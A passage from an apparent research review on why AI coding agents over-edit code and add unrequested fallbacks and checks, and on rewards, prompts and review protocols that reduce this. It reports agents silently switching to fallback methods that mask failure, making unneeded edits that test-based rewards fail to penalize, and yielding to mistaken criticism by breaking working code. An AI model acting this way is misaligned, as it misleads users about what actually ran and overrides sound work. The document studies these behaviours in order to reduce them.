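Zhan and colleagues call test-only rewards the root cause of over-editing, which is a stronger claim than their results support, because the models over-edited before training with those rewards began. At that point, at least half of the models' edits were imprecise by the paper's measure, and they changed about two-thirds of the correct programs. The models' developer had already trained them to follow instructions, possibly with test-based rewards. The experiment therefore shows what more training of this kind does to a finished model, but not what first caused the over-editing.

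It is unclear whether the effect grows or shrinks in larger models. After training, models of every size left fewer correct programs untouched, but the drop was smallest at 27B. On harder repairs, including bugs that span several lines or occur in whole repositories, precision fell 2.7 points at 4B, rose 0.1 at 9B and fell 9.0 at 27B.

Results on real repository issues are also mixed. On the SWE-bench Verified issues that it solved, the untrained 27B model changed 62% more lines than the official patch, while the model trained on tests alone changed 47% more. But when the official fix was already in place, the trained model broke 13.1% of the repositories, compared with 11.0% for the untrained model. A developer who looked only at patch length would conclude that training on tests had helped.

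Frontier models also over-edit in this setting. On the planted bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol had an edit precision of 61.5%, and three other recent models scored between 53% and 58%, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. All four were more precise than any of the models trained on tests alone. The developers of these four models use many kinds of training and publish few details, so this comparison is weak evidence of what test-based rewards contributed.

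Zhan and colleagues also measured the size and necessity of edits, but not their purpose. The extra lines could be input checks or rewritten loops, so the results are stronger evidence that tests fail to restrain over-editing than that tests teach defensive elaboration.

### Tests with invented requirements

Tests written by a language model can penalize an agent for leaving out something the task never needed. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for 164 short Python problems, using only the problem descriptions. They then ran each suite on solutions they knew to be correct or wrong. Suites written by four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

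One problem is to write a function that splits a string into groups of parentheses. The description doesn't mention malformed input, but the 14B model's test suite required the function to raise an error for it. The problem's reference solution doesn't raise one, so the reference solution fails the suite. An agent training on this suite would earn no reward unless it added a check that nobody had requested. In the threshold formula, this is a reviewer's false alarm with a penalty equal to the full reward.

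Most of the bad suites, however, failed only because the 14B model had miscalculated an answer, which gives an agent no reason to add precautions. Only 34 of the model's 164 suites accepted the reference solution, but about 113 did after Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected values with the reference solution's actual output. The remaining 51 or so all required code to raise errors that the descriptions didn't mention.

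An agent would learn a different habit from those 51 suites than from the loyalty points test. It would fail them if it returned an empty list for malformed input, so they reward code that checks its input and raises errors. Under GRPO, the agent would learn this only if at least one attempt in a group included the required check. Otherwise all the attempts would fail, and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

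More capable models did better, but not reliably. Without reasoning first, GPT-5.1 wrote test suites that accepted 36% of correct solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote suites that accepted 44%. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning first raised Opus's acceptance rate from 49% to 79%. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 39% to 32%, which may be due to chance.

Developers can filter out most of these suites by discarding any that reject a known correct solution. The Qwen2.5 suites that survived this filter rejected about 5% of correct solutions or less, but only 20% to 39% of the suites survived. The Qwen Team's pipeline for turning pull requests into training tasks similarly requires the tests to pass on the repaired code. The filter can't remove a requirement that the known solution happens to meet, so if a developer's original fix contains a useless check, a test for that check will survive.

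Chen and colleagues trained models with flawed answer keys for word and number problems. They did not use flawed test suites, so their experiments did not test the reasonable prediction that such suites make agents more defensive.

### Why agents write fallbacks

Many programmers who use coding agents blame reinforcement learning for defensive code. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke gives the example of asking OpenAI's Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic with a particular algorithm. An agent will typically write a second, simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, and switch to it silently if the first one fails. Someone trying out the algorithm may then unknowingly judge the fallback instead. Goedecke's "best guess" is that code with fallbacks succeeded more often during training.

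The blog post *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check* gives a slightly different explanation, which is that agents earn rewards for working code and are not penalized for length or poor quality. Its example is a line of code that checks whether the settings contain a configuration, whether the configuration contains a height, and whether the height is a whole number. Karpathy also blames reinforcement learning in his complaint that models are afraid of exceptions.

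All three accounts are conjecture. They are consistent with how test-based rewards are calculated, but none of the writers had compared models trained in different ways. Researchers could check directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with tests that accept default values and the other with tests that include cases that pass only if an error surfaces. If test-based rewards teach models to write fallbacks, the first copy should write more of them.

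Training text is a plausible alternative explanation for defensive code. Models learn to program by imitating existing code, much of which comes from tutorials and public projects that contain many input checks. Artificial training data can make this worse. Kadam describes a case in which repeated revisions to improve security produced "overengineered and low quality code", and training on that code made models' output less useful. If training text is the main cause, models should already write defensive code before any reinforcement learning. Researchers could check this by comparing saved versions of an open model from each stage of its training.

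Preference tuning could have the same effect. Raters' preference for longer code answers explains long documentation and unrequested features better than tests do, because tests don't reward either. Preference tuning could also explain fallbacks. A rater who runs the loyalty points page may prefer a balance of 0 to a crash, and the version that showed 0 also did better on the test.

Goedecke also mentions hidden system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to its product. These can't be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues ran frontier models in a minimal setup with a single command-line tool, and the models still did unnecessary checking. Zhan and colleagues wrote their own system prompt telling the models to fix only the bugs, and the models still over-edited. A company's hidden instructions could still strengthen or weaken an existing habit.

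Finally, companies may want this behavior. A customer who can't read code may be happier with a program that displays something than with one that stops at an error. But Anthropic's guide explains how to get less validation from its models, so Anthropic, at least, doesn't think extra checks are right for everyone.

These causes can also work together. A model might learn to write fallbacks from human code, write more of them because raters prefer programs that don't crash, and keep writing them because its tests don't penalize them. Test-based rewards are the least certain of these causes as the origin of the habit. They are the most convincing explanation for why it persists, because a reward that ignores unneeded code doesn't directly train the model to stop writing it.

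## Training rewards that count unneeded edits

If unneeded edits persist because test-based rewards don't penalize them, developers can add a penalty, but it is difficult to measure which edits were unneeded. The simplest rewards penalize the size of an edit, so they treat a useful null check and a useless one alike. Other methods train a model on patches known to be small. The most direct reward uses tests to find which changed lines the repair depends on.

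### Penalizing the size of an edit

Zhu and colleagues turned their measure of over-editing into a reward. A repair that fails its tests earns −0.2, and a repair that passes earns

```
reward = 0.1 − excess
```

The excess is how much more the repair changes than the known fix does. In the earlier example, 50 tokens of input checks in a 100-token function gave an excess of 0.33. That repair would earn −0.23, slightly less than code that doesn't work. Any other working repair with an excess above 0.3 would also earn less than code that doesn't work.

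This reward fits the threshold formula. Suppose an unneeded check adds 0.05 to the excess, or about five tokens in a 100-token function. Leaving out a check that the tests require lowers the reward by 0.3, the difference between passing and failing. The agent should then add the check only if the chance that the tests require it exceeds 0.05/(0.05 + 0.3), or about 14%. If the reward depended only on the tests, the threshold would be zero.

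A penalty that applies from the start could make a model neglect correctness. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, therefore switch theirs on only when the model is already doing well. Their algorithm, EA-GRPO (edit-aware GRPO), compares several attempts at the same bug, as GRPO does. If fewer than 80% of the attempts pass, every passing attempt earns 1. Above that level, a passing attempt earns

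```
reward = 1 − β × sigmoid((edit size − mean) / standard deviation)
```

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the passing attempts in the group, and failed attempts receive 0. The sigmoid maps the result to between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05 in the best version.

A tiny penalty for edit size influences training much more once the model succeeds every time than while it still fails sometimes. Suppose five of six attempts pass, four by changing one line and one by changing ten. The short repairs get a reward of 0.98 and the long one 0.96. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, the short repairs have an advantage of 0.46 and the long one 0.39, so training reinforces both almost equally. If the sixth attempt also passes with a one-line change, the rewards differ only because of edit size, and standardization magnifies that difference. The short repairs then have an advantage of 0.45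 and the long one −2.24.

Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way and measured how often it passed the tests with an edit no larger than the reference fix. On Python functions, the share was 61% before training, 47% after training that rewarded only passing the tests, and 82% after EA-GRPO. On Verilog, a language for designing chips, the shares were 37%, 8% and 68%. In both languages, the model passed the tests about as often after EA-GRPO as after test-only training. The Verilog result is much stronger evidence that test-only rewards encourage over-editing than the small drops in precision that Zhan and colleagues found, though it comes from an older model.

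*BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a size penalty in the scores that its reward model learns to predict. Each trial patch gets points for applying cleanly and for the share of tests it passes, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the edit up to a cap. The reward model's input is the patch without the bug report. Li and colleagues found that this led to more repairs than including the full context (40.7% of SWE-bench Verified against 38.9%), but it leaves the model no information about whether the bug called for a null check. Their experiments vary other parts of the system but not the size penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

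### Learning from small patches

Developers can also train a model to reproduce examples of small repairs, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They introduced bugs into 4,141 programs for training, then tested the model on the same kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds.

The model trained to imitate the known fixes repaired 93% of the familiar bugs but only 46% of the new ones, and its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. It seems to have learned to reverse particular kinds of bugs rather than to repair code with small edits. The model trained by reinforcement learning with the excess-distance reward repaired 80% of the familiar bugs and 78% of the new ones, and its general coding score was almost unchanged.

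Two other methods trained the model on its own attempts. One fine-tuned it on its smallest passing repairs, and the other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to favor its smallest passing repair over its largest. Both fixed about as many new bugs as reinforcement learning with the edit penalty, but with roughly twice the excess (0.107 and 0.092, against 0.050). Without the penalty, reinforcement learning repaired 73.5% of the new bugs with an excess of 0.189, so the penalty removed about three-quarters of the excess without reducing repairs.

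*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on corrected programs but doubles the weight of tokens that the correction keeps from the buggy program, so the model learns to copy by default. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the corrected program the same weight.

One of the paper's examples comes from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. A loop stopped at the first option whose value was not affirmative, when it should have skipped that option and continued. The fix replaces `break` with `continue`. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model made this fix but also added an unnecessary guard against null or empty text, while the PAFT version changed only the one word.

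On Defects4J, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B repaired 6.1% of bugs on a single attempt after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.1% after PAFT. Its working repairs changed 94 characters on average after ordinary fine-tuning and 81 after PAFT. Besides giving extra weight to copied tokens, PAFT trains on the prompt as well as the answer and presents small edits first. With only those last two changes, the model repaired 8.3% of bugs and changed 111 characters on average, so the extra weight appears to help.

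In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, RECAP, to shrink the coding agent's patches, leaving the agent itself unchanged. Training required pairs of bloated and concise patches for the same problem. GPT-5.2 produced most of the bloated ones, either by writing long patches from scratch or by inflating developers' patches according to rules such as adding case-by-case checks or catching an error in the calling code instead of fixing its cause. Some training examples began with a concise patch that RECAP had to return unchanged. After fine-tuning RECAP, they used DPO to train it to prefer the developer's patch to its own larger attempts.

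Luo, Keung and colleagues then applied RECAP to patches from four agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, the original patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches. After RECAP shortened them, they changed 4% more. RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked and fixed 121 that had failed.

### Testing which lines the repair needed

Zhan and colleagues examined attempts by untrained models and found that small edits were only slightly more likely to pass the tests, with a correlation of 0.13 to 0.14. A reward for small edits therefore gives a model little help in fixing bugs. Their own method, PreciseCoder, gives credit only for changed lines that contributed to the repair. It needs a reference fix for each training program and works in three steps:

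1. It matches each block of the model's changes with the part of the reference fix that repairs the same fault.
2. It takes the fully repaired program, replaces that part of the reference fix with the model's block, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has repaired the fault.
3. It finds the smallest part of the model's block that still repairs the fault. These are the essential lines.

Recall is the share of faults that the model repaired. Precision is the number of essential lines in successful blocks divided by all the lines the model changed. The credit for each fault can't exceed the length of the reference fix plus a small allowance. PreciseCoder combines the two measures in an F1 score, which is low if either one is low, and adds the test result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

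```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
reward = (1 − λ) × test result + λ × F1
```

The mixing weight λ is one third. If the whole program passes, PreciseCoder sets recall to 1, because the model must have repaired every fault.

Suppose one line of the shop's loyalty points function has the wrong column name. Patch A corrects only that line. Patch B corrects it and also changes nine other lines to add type checks and a fallback. Both patches pass the tests.

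| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 1 | 10 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Reward from tests alone | 1 | 1 |
| PreciseCoder's raw reward | 1 | 0.73 |

For a one-line bug, a working patch of `n` lines has an F1 of `2/(n + 1)`, so the first few unneeded lines account for most of the penalty. The second line lowers the reward by 0.11 and the eleventh by only 0.005. A working patch of 60 lines would still score 0.68, while a failing patch can score at most 0.33. Working code always scores higher than broken code under this reward, unlike under Zhu and colleagues'. But once a patch is heavily padded, the agent has little reason to stop adding to it.

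### Standardizing tests and edits separately

GRPO would add the two terms and then standardize the total within each group of attempts. When all six attempts pass, their test results are identical and cancel out, so standardization scales the differences in F1 to the same size whether λ is 0.01 or 0.9. In groups with both passes and failures, λ does affect the result, so the effect of a given λ varies between groups.

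Zhan and colleagues therefore use a method from *GDPO* (2026). It standardizes the test results and the F1 scores separately within the group, takes their weighted sum, and rescales the sums across the whole training batch. This also solves a problem described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), where adding rewards before standardizing them can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage.

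In a group of two attempts, adding the rewards before standardizing them always gives the better attempt an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether the better attempt won on both tests and edits or only on edits. Standardizing each reward separately gives an attempt 1 if it wins on both and one third if it wins only on edits, before the batch rescaling.

Separate standardization also limits how much a high F1 score can help a failing attempt. In a group of six, the standardized test results of a passing and a failing attempt differ by at least 2, and their standardized F1 scores differ by at most about 3.5. With weights of two thirds and one third, passing adds at least 1.33 to the difference in advantage and a higher F1 score adds at most 1.15, so a passing attempt always gets the larger advantage. This holds for any λ below 0.37.

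The F1 score also provides feedback where tests provide none. Zhan and colleagues applied each reward to the attempts from one training run. Under tests alone, 65% of the groups of six attempts would have given the model nothing to learn from, compared with 48% under EA-GRPO and 39% under PreciseCoder. In most of the groups in that 39%, all six attempts had returned the same correct fix.

### Results on planted bugs

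Zhan and colleagues compared these methods on the planted bugs described earlier. Each cell gives the share of buggy programs repaired and the average number of lines changed.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.5%, 15.3 lines | 41.2%, 13.7 lines | 72.9%, 7.4 lines |
| Tests only | 55.1%, 13.8 lines | 63.9%, 11.9 lines | 76.3%, 7.9 lines |
| EA-GRPO | 53.3%, 3.7 lines | 59.3%, 3.5 lines | 77.3%, 2.7 lines |
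| RECAP | 38.1%, 2.9 lines | 47.6%, 2.7 lines | not tested |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3%, 3.0 lines | 62.5%, 3.0 lines | 79.3%, 2.6 lines |

PreciseCoder repaired about as many programs as test-only training at every model size, while changing a quarter to a third as many lines. On the 4B model, its edit precision was 65%, compared with 30% after test-only training.

Zhan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that rewarding small edits reduces the number of programs repaired. EA-GRPO repaired fewer programs than test-only training at 4B and 9B but slightly more at 27B, and the 4B gap is small enough to be chance. RECAP's figures are low mostly because of the model it started from. It fixed slightly more programs than that model did, with shorter repairs. Zhan and colleagues trained their own version of RECAP without the DPO step, because DPO hadn't helped in their setting.

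Models trained with PreciseCoder or EA-GRPO also left more correct programs unchanged than models given test-only training, although every training program had a bug. The share left unchanged was 46% to 52% with PreciseCoder, 43% to 47% with EA-GRPO, and 19% to 31% with test-only training. Models trained with PreciseCoder therefore still edited about half of the correct programs.

Including correct programs in the training data helped more. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 of them to test-only training and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged. The 4B model then left 74% of new correct programs unchanged, but it repaired 50.6% of buggy ones instead of 55.1%. The 9B model showed a similar trade-off. Training on correct programs also made repairs smaller. The 4B model changed 3.8 lines per buggy program instead of 13.8, even though the training did not penalize edits to buggy programs.

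The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of what PreciseCoder changed. On correct programs, the 9B model often proposed a possible bug, checked it and rejected it. It left 68% of programs unchanged in the quarter of cases where it proposed the most bugs, and 21% in the quarter where it proposed the fewest. After test-only training, the figure stayed near 30% regardless of how many bugs the model proposed. Zhan and colleagues also gave the 9B model's reasoning about each buggy program to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its precision rose from 61.5% to 66.1%, perhaps because the reasoning usually quoted the faulty line.

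All of these results concern how many lines changed and whether the changes were needed. None of the experiments counted defensive checks before and after training, so they don't show whether the rewards remove such checks faster than other unneeded edits.

### When the penalty is too strong

A strong enough penalty on additions makes the model leave out changes that the repair needs. Zhan and colleagues varied the reward for the 4B model to find out which parts of the reward mattered.

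| Reward | Programs repaired | Edit precision | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Tests and F1 (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |
| Tests and precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| F1 alone | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |

Training on F1 alone changed the fewest lines but also repaired the fewest programs. Per 100 programs, it changed about 50 fewer lines than PreciseCoder but left five more programs broken, a poor trade-off in almost any project. PreciseCoder changed about 1,080 fewer lines per 100 programs than test-only training, without repairing fewer programs.

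Whether λ was above zero mattered more than how large it was. In a separate set of runs with ordinary GRPO, raising λ from zero to one sixth increased precision from 33% to 64% and lowered the repair rate by 2.9 points. Raising it further, to five sixths, changed the results little. This fits the arithmetic for groups in which every attempt passes, where any positive λ has the same effect.

The other methods are more sensitive to their settings. When Ke and colleagues raised EA-GRPO's β from 0.05 to 0.25, the Python pass rate fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. With a β of 0.2 and a penalty that applied once half the attempts passed, the pass rate fell to 85.1%.

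PAFT's weight on copied tokens has a similar limit, because if the weight is too high, the model learns to copy the bug. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowered the repair rate from 10.1% to 8.2%. In a 100-token function with a one-token fix, the corrected token has 1% of the total weight in ordinary fine-tuning of the answer, 0.5% when copied tokens count double, and 0.25% when they count four times.

RECAP cut too much when Luo, Keung and colleagues left out the DPO step. The agents' original patches resolved an average of 325 of the 500 issues. They resolved 276 after the fine-tuned model shortened them, and 332 when the model was also trained with DPO. It is unclear why DPO helped so much, because it taught the model to reject patches that were larger than the developers'.

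### What counts as needed

EA-GRPO needs only tests, because it compares the sizes of the model's own passing attempts. Zhu and colleagues' reward also needs the size of a good fix, and PAFT and RECAP need examples of good fixes. PreciseCoder needs both tests and a reference fix, and its extra test runs lengthen training by 5% to 7%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a model-written fix could serve as the reference when there is no human-written one. But under Zhu and colleagues' reward, a reference with ten unneeded lines would let the agent add about ten unneeded lines without penalty.

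Correct repairs can also look very different from the reference. Li and colleagues found that 41% of their system's correct repairs shared less than half of their tokens with the developer's patch. When they rewarded similarity to that patch instead of passing tests, the share of issues resolved fell from 38.3% to 35.6%. PreciseCoder runs the model's block, so a differently worded fix in the same place can earn full credit, but a valid fix in another function might still earn little because it may not match any part of the reference.

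A needed check that no test covers is a harder problem. Suppose an agent is fixing a typing error in the phone number function and notices that customers may leave the field blank. The reference fix corrects only the typing error, and no test uses a blank number. Adding a check for blank numbers makes the patch larger, which lowers the reward under every method that penalizes edits, though not under test-only rewards. In the threshold formula, the expected penalty for the omission is zero and the penalty for the addition is positive, so the threshold is 100% and the agent should never add the check.

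For a narrow bug report, that may be acceptable, because many developers would rather hear about a second problem than find an unrequested fix in the patch. It would be worse for new code, where nobody else has handled the blank field. An edit penalty therefore makes good tests more important, because it gives the agent a reason to omit whatever the tests don't check.

### From short programs to repositories

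Most of this training used short programs, but some of its effects carry over to other code. Zhu and colleagues tested their Python-trained 4B model on Java bugs from Defects4J that lay within a single method. It changed 35 tokens per working repair instead of 52, and its repair rate was about the same (7.0% against 7.4%). With so few repairs, the result shows only that training in one language can lead to smaller edits in another.

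PreciseCoder's results on SWE-bench Verified are more informative. After PreciseCoder training, the 9B model resolved 32.7% of issues, compared with 28.1% after test-only training and 27.1% after EA-GRPO. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the official ones, compared with 58% more after test-only training and 37% more after EA-GRPO. The advantage was smaller at 27B, where PreciseCoder resolved 70.8% of issues and test-only training 69.5%, a difference of about seven issues. Their patches were 42% and 47% larger than the official ones, respectively. When the official fix was already in place, the PreciseCoder model broke 8.9% of repositories, compared with 13.1% after test-only training.

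Luo, Keung and colleagues report a much worse result for Ke and colleagues' method, which resolved 49 to 102 fewer issues than the four agents they tested. But they had a model trained with that method write the patches itself, replacing agents that ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Most of the gap probably comes from using a weaker model rather than from the edit penalty.

RECAP and BOOSTAPR both target bugs in whole repositories. RECAP's shortened patches added 40% fewer net lines than the developers' own patches. It may have removed waste the developers had left in, or useful code that the tests don't cover. No experiment here trained a model to add new features with fewer unneeded edits. That would probably be harder, because a reference patch for a new feature shows only one of many reasonable designs.

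## Changing instructions, reviews and finished patches

Most people who use coding agents cannot retrain them, but they can change what they ask for, how they criticize the result, and what they remove before merging it. These remedies don't change the model, so people have to apply them on every task.

### One clause in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for a small change. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on damaged Python functions, the ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version added only "but keep as much of the original code as possible." Across the 50 model settings, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. If all of the excess were added code, a 100-token function would gain about 15 unneeded tokens instead of 25.

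The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the repair rate rose in 40 of them. The models that over-edited most also improved most. The excess for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed. Smaller open models responded in much the same way.

The repair rate rose when models were asked to make fewer changes, perhaps because a model that rewrites less has fewer chances to break something. If the extra checks had been helping models pass the tests, the rate should have fallen. But the repair rate doesn't measure the value of checks that would have mattered only in cases the tests didn't cover.

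The clause left two-thirds of the excess in place, and it may help less in larger projects. Goel and colleagues cite a finding by Luo, Keung and colleagues that requests for minimal patches barely help when agents work on whole repositories. This may be because much of the excess there is new code, which an agent can add while keeping all of the original.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic tells developers that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, needless abstractions and unrequested flexibility. It provides a sample instruction not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that can't happen".

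Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps the user didn't ask for. It advises developers to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step", because Opus 5 already checks its work and these instructions make it check too much. Some unneeded work may therefore come from prompts that developers wrote for earlier models that did too little.

The prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* forbids broad `try` blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks", such as the loyalty points function returning 0 when it failed. But the same prompt calls for comprehensiveness and a "bias to action", and it requires every run to end with either an edit or an explicit blocker and a question. An agent that finds the bug already fixed has no obvious way to comply without editing something. On FixedBench, giving agents the option of reporting that the bug was gone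 reduced needless edits, but it also made them leave faulty code unfixed more often.

When a user requests a review, the Codex prompt tells the agent to look for bugs, risks, changes that break existing behavior, and missing tests. Unneeded code is not on the list. If the agent finds no problems, it should still mention remaining risks or gaps in the tests.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells newer models to skip new tests unless the user or project requires them or the tests would catch a specific regression that existing ones would miss. It also tells them to avoid unnecessary helper functions and abstractions, though it opens by telling them to be thorough "above all".

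Both companies evidently regard silent fallbacks and unrequested structure as faults, and they expect developers to correct them for each model. Neither guide explains where these habits come from or reports how much the sample instructions reduce them. OpenAI says it tuned the Codex prompt on internal tests of qualities including correctness, completeness and bias for action, but it does not list patch size among them.

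Willison reports that lists of things not to do can make the latest models' results worse. Anthropic removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

### Removing code after the agent has finished

Another option is to let the agent write without restrictions and cut the surplus code afterwards. Goel and colleagues tried this on successful patches from SWE-bench Verified. They ran the cleanup methods without the benchmark's tests, because a developer with a new bug report would not have such tests.

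They first checked whether agents add unneeded code because they keep working too long. For each run, they examined the patch at the moment when the agent's own tests first passed. The patches contained almost as much unneeded code then as at the end, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

For the second method, a self-audit, the researchers showed a model its own finished patch and the bug report. The model had to justify every change and drop any it couldn't. In some cases a closely related model did the audit because the original was unavailable.

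The third method, test-based pruning, removes one block of code at a time and runs the agent's tests along with the project's existing ones. If they all pass, the block stays out. The method never removes the last remaining block.

Goel and colleagues judged the removals by the stricter of their two standards, which also counts a block as needed if it changes behavior the way the developer's patch does.

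| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and existing tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only blocks that both the audit and pruning reject | 27.1% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Pruning is riskier than the last column suggests. It could run on only 2,495 patches, mainly because the other runs had no separate test command to reuse. Of those patches, 1,468 had a single block of code, which the procedure always keeps. The roughly 270 failures must therefore all come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

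Most of the blocks that pruning wrongly removed handled cases that no available test covered. The check for a blank phone number could be wrongly removed for the same reason.

Whether either method is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose a needed block than to keep an unneeded one. The self-audit removed 813 unneeded blocks and 425 needed ones, or about 1.9 unneeded blocks for each needed one. Pruning with both sets of tests removed about 0.9 unneeded blocks for each needed one. If losing a needed block does ten times as much harm as keeping an unneeded one, applying either method automatically does more harm than good. Either method would be safer if it only suggested cuts for a developer to consider.

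In the audit, models were better than these totals imply at recognizing code that changed the program in ways the developer's patch did not. They dropped 40.5% of those blocks, compared with 2.6% of the blocks that the benchmark's tests required. They worked only from the text of the patch, without tools. An agent that could read the calling code might learn that the shop's customer always exists and remove the unnecessary check, but Goel and colleagues did not test this.

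Unneeded blocks are harder to identify than to remove safely. When Goel and colleagues removed all 2,717 blocks that their stricter standard classed as unneeded, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed.

They also propose pruning supervised fine-tuning examples so that models learn from leaner patches. They have not tested this, and it may be risky. In their own results, a third of the agents' blocks that the benchmark's tests didn't need matched the developer's behavior, so pruning with those tests alone would teach models to leave out some useful code. Developers who have the original human patch could use the stricter standard instead.

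### Responding to mistaken criticism

A sound, compact patch can still grow if a reviewer wrongly objects and the agent gives in. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested how Google's Gemini models respond when a simulated user says their work is wrong but doesn't name a failing case. In one example, an agent's code passed all 153 tests, but after such a complaint the agent rewrote it and three tests failed.

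On SWE-Interact, a benchmark of coding tasks with several rounds of conversation, four models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. When Bui had models review fixed patches, a complaint with no evidence about the location of any fault lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement in question.

In Bui's method, the agent writes a private record before it reads the user's reply. The record lists the main claims about the work, the evidence for each one, such as a passing test, and the agent's confidence in it from 0 to 1. The agent then follows these rules:

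| Confidence in the disputed claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported case and revise only if there is an error |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before editing | Fix that part and keep the rest |

With the record, the same four models made unnecessary edits after 23% to 50% of mistaken complaints.

The record protected sound work better when agents wrote it before reading the criticism. In another experiment, agents had completed reports and calculations, of which 75 were sound and 25 flawed. Without the record, they spoiled 54.7% of the sound ones after mistaken criticism, compared with 12.0% when they wrote the record before reading the criticism and 45.3% when they wrote it afterwards. They still fixed 23 of the 25 flawed pieces after valid criticism, compared with 24 without the record.

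Telling an agent to stand firm works less well than a record of separate claims. On a set of academic questions, stronger instructions to resist made the models reject more valid hints as well as more mistaken ones. In unfinished coding tasks, such instructions led one model to leave its code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports. With the record, the model attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports, though 11 is a small number.

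Bui also tested finished patches, using hidden tests to check whether each complaint was valid. The record made all four models less likely to break a requirement that their code already met. The share of patches that passed in the end rose for three models and fell from 40.7% to 38.6% for the fourth.

The experiments used only Gemini models and simulated users, whose mistaken complaints were usually brief. Bui, who works at Google, counted unnecessary edits but did not sort them by content, so it is unclear how many added defensive code. The method also does not remove the incentive to make unnecessary edits. If a reviewer gives a lower score to an agent that asks for a failing case, and developers train on those scores, the agent will learn to make the edit instead.

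### A review protocol

Feedback is fair if the expected penalty (detection rate times charge) matches the actual harm for both omissions and unneeded additions, and if false alarms are rare. That suggests a review in five steps:

1. **Ask about each fault separately.** The reviewer answers two questions, "What does the task need that the patch lacks?" and "What could the author remove?" Either answer can be "nothing".
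2. **Require a failing case for each alleged omission.** The reviewer names an input and the wrong result it produces, and runs the case if possible. A complaint without a case doesn't lower the score.
3. **Require a reason for each addition.** The agent names the input, calling code or requirement that makes the addition necessary, and the reviewer checks that this is true.
4. **Plant faults of both kinds.** Some patches in the reviewer's queue lack a needed check, some contain a useless one, and some are sound. The results give the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates.
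5. **Set the charges from actual costs.** Whoever runs the project estimates the harm of each kind of fault from outages, review time and maintenance, and divides it by the detection rate.

Suppose a missing check does 10 units of harm and a useless one does 1, and reviewers detect 50% of planted omissions and 20% of planted unneeded additions. The penalty for each detected fault should then be its harm divided by its detection rate, which is 20 points for an omission (10/0.5) and 5 points for an addition (1/0.2). This makes the expected penalties 10 and 1, the same as the harm.

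These penalties can still encourage padding if reviewers raise too many false alarms. If reviewers demand a particular useless check in 10% of the patches that lack it, an agent loses 2 points on average by leaving it out and 1 point by adding it, so it does better to add it. Leaving the check out becomes the better choice only when the false-alarm rate falls below 5%, which the second step is meant to achieve.

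Very low detection rates are also a problem. If reviewers detected only 1% of useless checks, the penalty for each one detected would be 100 points, and wrongly flagging one needed check would outweigh almost everything else in the review. Raising the detection rate first would be better, for example by showing reviewers a shorter version of the patch.

Researchers have tested parts of this protocol, but not the whole.

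| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate questions | A reminder that removal was free led more people to remove a Lego block. Asking a judge model to look for omissions in clinical notes also produced many more false alarms. |
| A failing case for each omission | Jin and Chen cut GPT-4o's false rejections by running its proposed fixes. Bui's agents asked for failing cases, but no experiment required reviewers to supply them. |
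| A reason for each addition | Goel and colleagues' self-audit tested this with the model as its own reviewer. |
| Planted faults | Fox and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used them to measure judge models, but not to calibrate reviewers of patches. |
| Charges based on costs | Untested. The calculation follows from the threshold formula. |

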